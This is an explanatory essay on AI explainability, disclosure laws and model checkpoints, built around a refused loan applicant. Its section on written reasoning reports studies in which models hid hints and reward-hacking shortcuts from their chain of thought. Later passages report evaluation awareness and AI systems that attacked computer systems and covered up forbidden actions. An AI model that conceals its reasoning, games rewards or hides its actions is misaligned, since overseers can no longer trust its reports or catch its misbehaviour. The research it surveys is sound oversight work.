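Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another. Nearly all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from LIME and SHAP, because they are on different scales. They instead compared which variables ranked highest, in what order, and whether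 each raised or lowered the prediction.

The researchers turned these comparisons into measures. Suppose SHAP and LIME each list the five variables that mattered most to Ruth's refusal. If three variables are on both lists, the feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. If only one of those three has the same position on both lists, the rank agreement is 1/5, or 0.2.

They then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of model and four datasets. One dataset covered 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 variables each, and another covered criminal defendants with seven. The methods generally disagreed more about the loan applicants, possibly because more variables leave more room for disagreement. If so, they may disagree even more about a model with 300 variables. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, LIME and a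 version of SHAP ranked regions of a picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two other methods that ranked individual pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as always preferring a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide.

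Some of this disagreement arises only because the methods answer different questions, but it can still cause problems for a forum. If SHAP attributes most of the refusal to the bank's mistake and LIME attributes it to Ruth's income, Larkfield can send the ombudsman whichever explanation it prefers without making anything up. The ombudsman could ask for both, or specify the method in advance.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This might make a model easier to work with, but it would not make the explanations right, since two methods can agree on a misleading answer.

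An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model works. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that includes race could reproduce the scores of a tool that never uses it. Rudin argues only that the formula could not establish what COMPAS computes. The scores might still be unfair to Black defendants, and people can check this from the outcomes without explaining the tool.

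Explanations are most valuable if they can reveal a fault nobody suspected. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the type of machine, not the patient's illness. She thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted irrelevant cues in image data, trained models that demonstrably relied on them, and tested whether three types of explanation revealed the cue to someone who did not know what to look for. None did so reliably, and they did worst with cues that are hard to see, like a slight blur in the background. Explanations that highlight parts of an image also sometimes indicated that a model used a cue when it did not.

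A printed word is easier to spot than a blur, so Rudin may be right about the X-rays. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is also more optimistic, and proposes a different measure by which some methods may detect unknown cues. It notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanations, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Larkfield's practical difficulty is that a clean explanation does not rule out a hidden fault.

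### What people do with an explanation

Even a perfectly accurate explanation may not help people make better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight variables, and only some participants could see how it worked. Those who saw the workings of the two-variable model were better at predicting its output, but no better at judging when to follow it. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, such as greatly overpricing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them.

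This result is awkward for Rudin as well as for the makers of post-hoc explanations, because the model in the experiment was interpretable. It probably matters who is reading and how much time they have. An analyst at a debt charity can spend an afternoon on Ruth's scorecard, while a Larkfield employee with 60 applications to approve before lunch may see a tidy list of reasons and assume someone has checked it.

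Krishna and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even data scientists misunderstood the explanation tools they were using. The studies also examined whether misleading explanations could persuade experts to deploy racially biased models.

More recent writing has mostly repeated these warnings. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) review research in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, or accept advice without checking it. They conclude that regulators should put more weight on whether a system's outputs are reliable in testing. They report no new experiment, and the research they review also supports the narrower conclusion that a company should test its explanations on the people who will use them.

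### Why a model's written reasoning can mislead

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary English, but those explanations may not show what produced the answers. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose Larkfield had a language model read Ruth's bank statements and recommend a decision, and its reasoning ended with "irregular income, so decline". The ombudsman could read that in a few seconds, but could not be sure that irregular income produced the recommendation.

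A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through many layers of calculation, whose intermediate results do not appear in the text. The written reasoning affects the answer because the model processes its own earlier words as it continues, but the layers can also use information that the written reasoning leaves out. Training does not remove this problem, because developers commonly reward a model for correct answers and for text that people like, and neither requires the model to describe its calculations accurately.

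MGH's *The AI Black Box* (2025), an explainer about medical AI, distinguishes between hard and easy problems. A model may need to write down intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, such as diagnosing a mysterious illness. On an easy one, such as spotting an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, it may already have the answer and explain it only because it has learned to. The written steps are better evidence in the hard case because the answer depends on them, though the model could still leave something out.

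Researchers can measure omissions by planting information and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model's answer changed when the hint was added, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

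In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a planted shortcut that earned the reward without a correct answer. The models learned to use the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, used ordinary questions without hints. The researchers asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. A model that answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, cannot have reached both answers by sound reasoning. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of pattern on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04%.

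Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did badly on one test and extremely well on the other. The tests measure different failures, since a model can answer consistently and still omit something that influenced its answer. Omissions are more worrying for accountability, because a lender's model that had learned to penalise certain postcodes could do so every time without mentioning it. Neither experiment gives a failure rate that would apply to Larkfield's loan reviews.

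These models are also nearly two years old, and newer ones can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found more generally that many of the properties that let people catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

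### Reading the inside of a neural network

The information missing from a model's written reasoning must still be somewhere in its calculations, and interpretability researchers try to find it there. As a neural network runs, each of its small units, called neurons, produces a number known as its activation. Researchers can record every activation, just as Ruth's analyst can record every tree, but both still have to work out what the numbers mean.

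For years the most ambitious goal was to take a network apart completely, identifying each component and how the components combine to produce behaviour. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track towards this goal, although AI was further ahead and moving quickly. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's turn towards specific safety problems on which it could measure progress.

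One obstacle was that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the original.

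Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, now thinks the field misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these sides in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found that about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

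Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If they are right, they are very good news for research, but they would not be enough to explain a decision. Ruth's analyst could read every question in every tree and still could not give her a reason, and a language model has far more neurons than Larkfield's model has questions.

Partial understanding can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons that respond to harmful text as detectors. These generally worked better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, which is harder with a classifier because someone has to know what to train it on.

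Researchers can also translate activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards closer reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

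Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases of evaluation awareness, in which the model could tell that it was being tested, that did not appear in anything the model wrote. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. Such checks are worthwhile because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description can score well and still contain something false. Each description is a post-hoc explanation of the model's internals and has some of the same weaknesses as SHAP's explanation of Ruth's refusal.

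By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also sees a growing need to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes.

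## Rules that require disclosure

Larkfield could run SHAP on Ruth's application and never tell her the result. Explanation methods help the people a model affects only if someone has to share the results with them, and companies often have reasons not to. Governments have therefore begun to require disclosure, in which an organisation gives the public, users or regulators information about a system and how it manages that system.

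The main laws are from the European Union and the United States, so they would not cover a loan in Britain. To see what Ruth would be entitled to under them, suppose she applies to Larkfield first from Dublin and then from Ohio.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers were publishing documents about their models before any law required it. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and describes its purpose, the uses its developer advises against, the data used to train and test it, and how well it performs for different groups of people. Their example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives separate error rates for older and younger men and women.

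A card for Larkfield's model might show that it overestimates defaults among self-employed people by two percentage points. Larkfield could then raise the cut-off for them or ask the vendor to correct the model, and a debt charity could complain on their behalf. Ruth would learn that the model tends to overestimate the risk for people like her, but not whether it did so in her case.

A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major release, and some are more than 200 pages long, with much of that about tests for dangerous abilities. The company chooses the tests, carries out most of them and decides what to publish.

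Voluntary model cards are often incomplete. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least consistently. A lender choosing a model would probably want to read the limitations and evaluation sections first.

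### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires much of this documentation for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider" and Larkfield is the "deployer", and the provider has most of the duties.

In the European Commission's edition of the Act, Article 11 requires the vendor to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must be clear and complete enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies with the law. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, starting with the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

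Article 13 sets out what the vendor must tell Larkfield. The instructions for use must give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups. They must also help Larkfield interpret the output. This would improve on Larkfield's present contract, which gives it no right to look inside the model. But the vendor has to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly oblige anyone to build that ability.

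The system must also keep automatic logs throughout its life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. The article sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A careful vendor would log each application and the model version that scored it, but the article does not explicitly require this for credit systems. It also does not require the vendor to keep old versions working for reruns.

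| Who learns something | Who must tell them | What they would learn about Larkfield's model |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The vendor, through an EU database | Its purpose, with a short description of its inputs and operating logic |
| Larkfield | The vendor, in the instructions for use | Its accuracy, and the conditions that reduce it |
| The regulator | The vendor, in the technical documentation | How the vendor designed, trained and tested it |
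| Ruth | Larkfield, if she asks | What part it played in her refusal, and the main elements of the decision |

The duties in Articles 11 to 13 have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

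The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date did not move. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). If Larkfield answered complaints with a chatbot, Ruth's right to know she was talking to a machine would start 16 months before the vendor's duty to document the model that refused her.

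An exemption for older systems matters more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified in July that one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later sales of the same model. The vendor could sell its 800 trees to one lender in November 2027 and to fifty more the following year, all without the new documentation. But systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 in any case.

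Credit models go out of date as borrowers and the economy change, so the vendor will eventually want to retrain this one. If retraining on newer loans counts as a significant change of design, lenders will lose the exemption fairly quickly. If it does not, an opaque model could stay outside the Act for many years.

### The right to an explanation

In the EU, Ruth would not have to wait for the AI Act, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

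The EU's highest court settled much of the argument in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had refused the contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

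An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought Dun & Bradstreet had complied, so CK went to court again. An expert told the Vienna court that CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same formula had produced over about a year, so that CK could check this information.

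In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

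This is close to the rerun that Ruth needs. Larkfield could tell her how the model would have scored her without the missed payment, whereas sending her 800 trees would not satisfy the Court. The ruling also gives Larkfield a good reason to require the vendor's help with reruns in its contract.

However, the ruling does not specify which changes to the data a company must describe. Larkfield could tell Ruth about her card balance instead of the missed payment. That explanation might be equally true, but it would not lead her to the bank's mistake. Ruth has a separate right under the GDPR to see the data and check it for errors, so she could find the missed payment that way if she were determined. She would then have to ask separately what difference it made.

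The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice broadened that coverage in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But a lender whose staff seriously reconsider every refusal could still fall outside the rule.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if an employee signs them. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

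It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It belongs to a chapter that the 2026 regulation did not postpone, which suggests it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then and the right covers nothing. A lender with an older model could also cite the exemption for systems already on the market.

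The GDPR could change too. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that a separate proposal to amend it still had to go through the EU's legislative process. In Britain, where Ruth actually lives, data protection law still gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

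### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before machine learning reached consumer credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Larkfield's letter, which told Ruth only that she did not meet its lending criteria, would break the law in Ohio, because Regulation B rules out notices that cite only the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score.

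The reasons a lender gives must describe factors that it actually considered or scored. But the official commentary on the rule states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It also allows a lender that uses a scoring system to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below people who only just qualified.

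A lender using a scorecard can make either comparison in a minute, but one using a model with 800 trees needs something like SHAP, whose weaknesses then affect the notice. Comparing Ruth with all applicants might put her card balance second on the list of reasons, while comparing her with those who only just qualified might put her address second, and both lists could be lawful.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the Bureau's guidance.

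The American notice is more useful to someone in Ruth's position than it sounds. It would probably list a missed payment as one of the reasons, and Ruth would know at once that her bank was to blame. If Larkfield had used a credit report, another federal law would also require it to name the credit bureau, and she could get a free copy of the report and dispute the entry. She would not learn whether the correction would get her the loan, as she might under the EU ruling. But she would get the notice without going to court, whereas CK was still trying to get her explanation more than five years after winning in the Austrian court.

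### California and New York on frontier models

The newest American disclosure laws apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and do not require notices to loan applicants. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than a credit-scoring vendor would use, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

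These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk, in part, as the risk that a single incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

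Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety framework, and the law does not define how safe a model must be. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the company fails to follow its framework or makes materially false statements about the risks. This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, which would be easier to comply with than precise ones.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

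Disclosures under both laws go mainly to the public and the state government. Neither law gives a person harmed by a frontier model the right to an explanation, though published frameworks and incident reports could help that person show what the company knew beforehand.

### How much AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, measures what the developers of large general-purpose models make public. The researchers write 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of an adequate disclosure, and ask companies to report against them. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its use and effects on society. The researchers give each company a point for every indicator it satisfies, let the companies respond to their scores,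 and then publish the results.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding down). IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

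The two years' scores are not directly comparable because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, made several of them harder to satisfy, and scored a different set of companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores average 21.5. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall in the average. The harder indicators must account for some of the rest.

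Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while those of Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by only 2 to 6 points under the same new indicators. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Declining can itself lower a company's score, because companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher. The December 2025 edition is still the latest.

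DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, although anyone can download the models they were scored on. Publishing a model's weights reveals very little about where the data came from or how the company handles complaints. Companies disclosed many tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers could not tell whether a good result came from the model's ability or from test questions in its training data.

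The Index counts disclosures, so a company with a dangerous model could score 95 out of 100. It is still useful because it turns a general complaint about secretive companies into 100 specific questions, and legislators can require companies to answer some of them.

### Ananny and Crawford's critique

*Seeing without Knowing* (2016), by the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues that seeing into a system is different from understanding it, and that neither gives anyone the power to govern it. Transparency can fail at any of three steps that its supporters tend to assume will happen: a company discloses something, people understand it, and they use it to make the company behave better.

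Ananny and Crawford describe ten limitations of transparency. A company can bury the important fact in a mass of material. Disclosure can expose vulnerable people as well as powerful ones. It can leave individuals to find, read and act on the information, which assumes they have the time and a choice of alternatives. Systems also change, so a disclosure may describe something that no longer exists. If nobody has the power to respond to what they learn, disclosure may just make them cynical.

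Most of this applies to Ruth. Suppose Larkfield tells her that her short time at her address added a point to her estimated risk. She understands this but can only wait. She could try another lender, but if the vendor has sold the same model to most of them, knowing how it works gives her no better options. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system of people, companies and machines, not just the algorithm. In Ruth's case, that would include the bank that recorded the payment wrongly and the manager who never asked about mistakes in credit records.

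Defenders of disclosure can reply that Ruth does not have to read anything herself, because journalists, researchers, charities and rival companies can investigate on behalf of thousands of people. ProPublica could study COMPAS because Florida's public-records law gave it access to defendants' scores. Its account of how the tool worked was open to serious criticism, but ProPublica published its data, and other researchers used them to test its claims and build alternatives to the tool.

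SB 53 led to a similar dispute within weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework and test results.

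The reply is convincing where skilled outsiders care enough to examine what companies disclose. Frontier models attract plenty of them, but a mid-sized lender's credit model might attract none. The reply also depends on someone with the power to act on what the outsiders find, such as a court or the California attorney general. Ananny and Crawford would agree, since they never argued that companies should keep everything secret. Their critique applies most strongly to laws that require publication but leave the public to check the disclosures and act on them.

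### Secrecy, security and tiered access

Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. The vendor does not want competitors to copy its model, and Larkfield does not want applicants to game it. A frontier developer that published exactly how its safeguards work, or which questions about biological weapons its model answers well, would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop.

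The strength of the argument about gaming depends on the variable. People who learn that card balances matter and pay off their cards may well become safer borrowers, but people who learn that the hour of application matters will apply at a different hour and be just as risky as before. In that second case, Larkfield has a better argument for dropping the variable than for hiding it. The security argument is much stronger, because one reader with bad intentions could do enormous harm. But it covers only certain technical details and would not justify hiding, for instance, whether a company ran any tests.

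Trade secrecy is the most common reason a person like Ruth doesn't get an answer. Austrian law generally let companies refuse access when an explanation would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that rule in CK's case. A company that claims a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

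This is tiered access, in which different audiences see different amounts. The public might get a summary, Larkfield the instructions for use, a regulator the full documentation, and Ruth a short explanation of her own case. Auditors may need more access than any of them. SB 53 similarly lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as secrecy and security allow, describe and justify what they removed.

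The EU has also added tiers of access. Under the 2026 regulation, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get documentation through the regulator that supervises the system. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office can order access and explanations, inspect premises and impose daily penalties if the company refuses to cooperate. National supervisors, rather than the AI Office, generally oversee systems from banks and other financial institutions.

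Tiered access answers most of the case for secrecy, because competitors learn nothing from a file that only a regulator reads. But everyone else has to trust that regulator. Ruth would never see the vendor's documentation, and she could not tell whether an official had studied it closely or had not read it at all.

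## Checkpoints before and after deployment

A checkpoint keeps a system from moving to its next stage, such as scoring real applicants or reaching the public, until someone has examined it. Without a checkpoint, the system can move ahead even if an official never reads the vendor's file.

### The five parts of a checkpoint

A working checkpoint has a trigger, required evidence, a criterion, someone who decides, and a consequence if the system fails. Suppose Larkfield had set one up for its 800-tree model, with the first real application as the trigger. Before then, the vendor would have had to run the model on 20,000 of Larkfield's past loans, none of them used in training. For every large group of borrowers, including the self-employed, the average predicted default rate would have had to be within one percentage point of the actual rate. Larkfield's head of risk would have decided whether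 the model passed, and if it failed, Larkfield would have kept its old scorecard.

If any one of these parts is missing, the checkpoint becomes a formality. If there is no trigger, the test may happen six months after launch, when Larkfield has already refused Ruth. If nobody has specified the evidence, the head of risk may sign off based on the vendor's brochure. If nobody sets the criterion before the results come in, people can call a two-point error for the self-employed "broadly acceptable" in the meeting where they first hear of it. If no particular person decides, a committee notes the results and each member assumes that another will object.

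The consequence is probably the easiest part to lose, because companies rarely plan for cancelling a launch. If Larkfield has already switched off the old scorecard, its head of risk would find it hard to refuse the new model, even if the written procedure allows it.

Continuous monitoring differs from a checkpoint because it collects information while a system runs but does not stop anything by itself. Larkfield could chart its defaults every week and keep lending regardless. The chart becomes part of a checkpoint if Larkfield decides in advance to suspend the model when the default rate reaches two points above forecast, until the head of risk has reviewed it. Other checkpoints after deployment start on a fixed date or when the vendor changes the model.

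Engineers also use "checkpoint" for a copy of a model's parameters saved during training, which they can go back to after a crash. Saved copies also help with checkpoints where someone makes a decision about the model, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Without them, the vendor cannot show that Larkfield is still using that version.

### Validating a model at an American bank

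Banks have more practice with this than most organisations. According to American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, institutions relied before the 2008 financial crisis on complex risk models that underestimated how far losses would coincide under extreme stress, and too few independent people challenged those models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, responded with guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and a third agency replaced it with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so suppose that an American bank of that size buys Larkfield.

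Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, checking whether it performs as expected and what its limits are. An urgent business need can justify using the model before validation. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. This exception is sensible in a real emergency, but a bank might also treat a sales target as urgent.

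Validators start with conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense. The 800 trees have no underlying theory for them to assess. The agencies accept that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical in such cases. Larkfield's validators could therefore use SHAP, despite its weaknesses, or measure how much worse a simple scorecard would do, which is close to what Rudin wanted companies to report.

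Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If Larkfield lends to 2,000 people whose estimated risk averages 4%, it should expect about 80 defaults. If 140 of them default, the bank would consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model. But this analysis covers only people who got a loan. If the model leads the bank to wrongly refuse gardeners, there are no repaid loans to reveal the mistake, and the bank could find out only by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. It may see little reason to do so, because the agencies define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and the losses they describe are mainly the bank's own.

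The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need the right skills, enough independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. A junior analyst at Larkfield might find the error for self-employed people and report it to the manager who bought the model. The analyst has the skills and perhaps the independence, but lacks the standing, so the manager can ignore the report.

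After launch, the bank should monitor whether changes in its products, customers or markets have made the model less reliable. All of this also applies to vendors' models. The agencies recognise that a bank may never see a vendor's code, data or methodology, but they still expect someone, inside or outside the bank, to validate the product. Larkfield's new owner would therefore have a good reason to renegotiate the contract with the vendor, though the guidance puts no pressure on the vendor to agree.

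The guidance also puts little direct pressure on the bank. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks a law or engages in unsafe or unsound practices. The American Banker piece predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their AI, and notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found the old SR 11-7 to be effectively a rule. Examiners may well keep asking, but a bank that skips validation can now cite the agencies' own statement in its defense.

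The agencies also left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers the 800-tree model but would not cover a language model that read Ruth's bank statements and recommended a decision. Banks have to choose their own controls for these systems. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, and the OCC has withdrawn its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The main concern in the American Banker piece is several AI agents working in one process, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Another question in the piece is whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent without making a phone call first.

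### Self-assessment in the EU and planned changes to medical AI

Unlike the American guidance, the EU AI Act creates a legally binding checkpoint. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check whether it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Once the postponed duties start, a provider that skips the assessment could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

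For credit scoring and most other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, providers assess themselves. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, as do many medical devices under their own safety laws. Larkfield's vendor would check its own quality management, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. A regulator can later hold the vendor to that declaration. But the vendor profits if the model passes, and nobody outside the company has to examine the model before the first sale.

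The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects whether the system complies with the Act. If the vendor writes down at the start that it will retrain the model every year on new loans, with the same variables and within stated limits on error, it could do so without a new assessment. According to the Act's preamble, the "significant change" that ends the exemption for older systems is in substance the same as a substantial modification. A model from before the deadline never had a first assessment, so its vendor should find it harder to argue that a retraining was planned.

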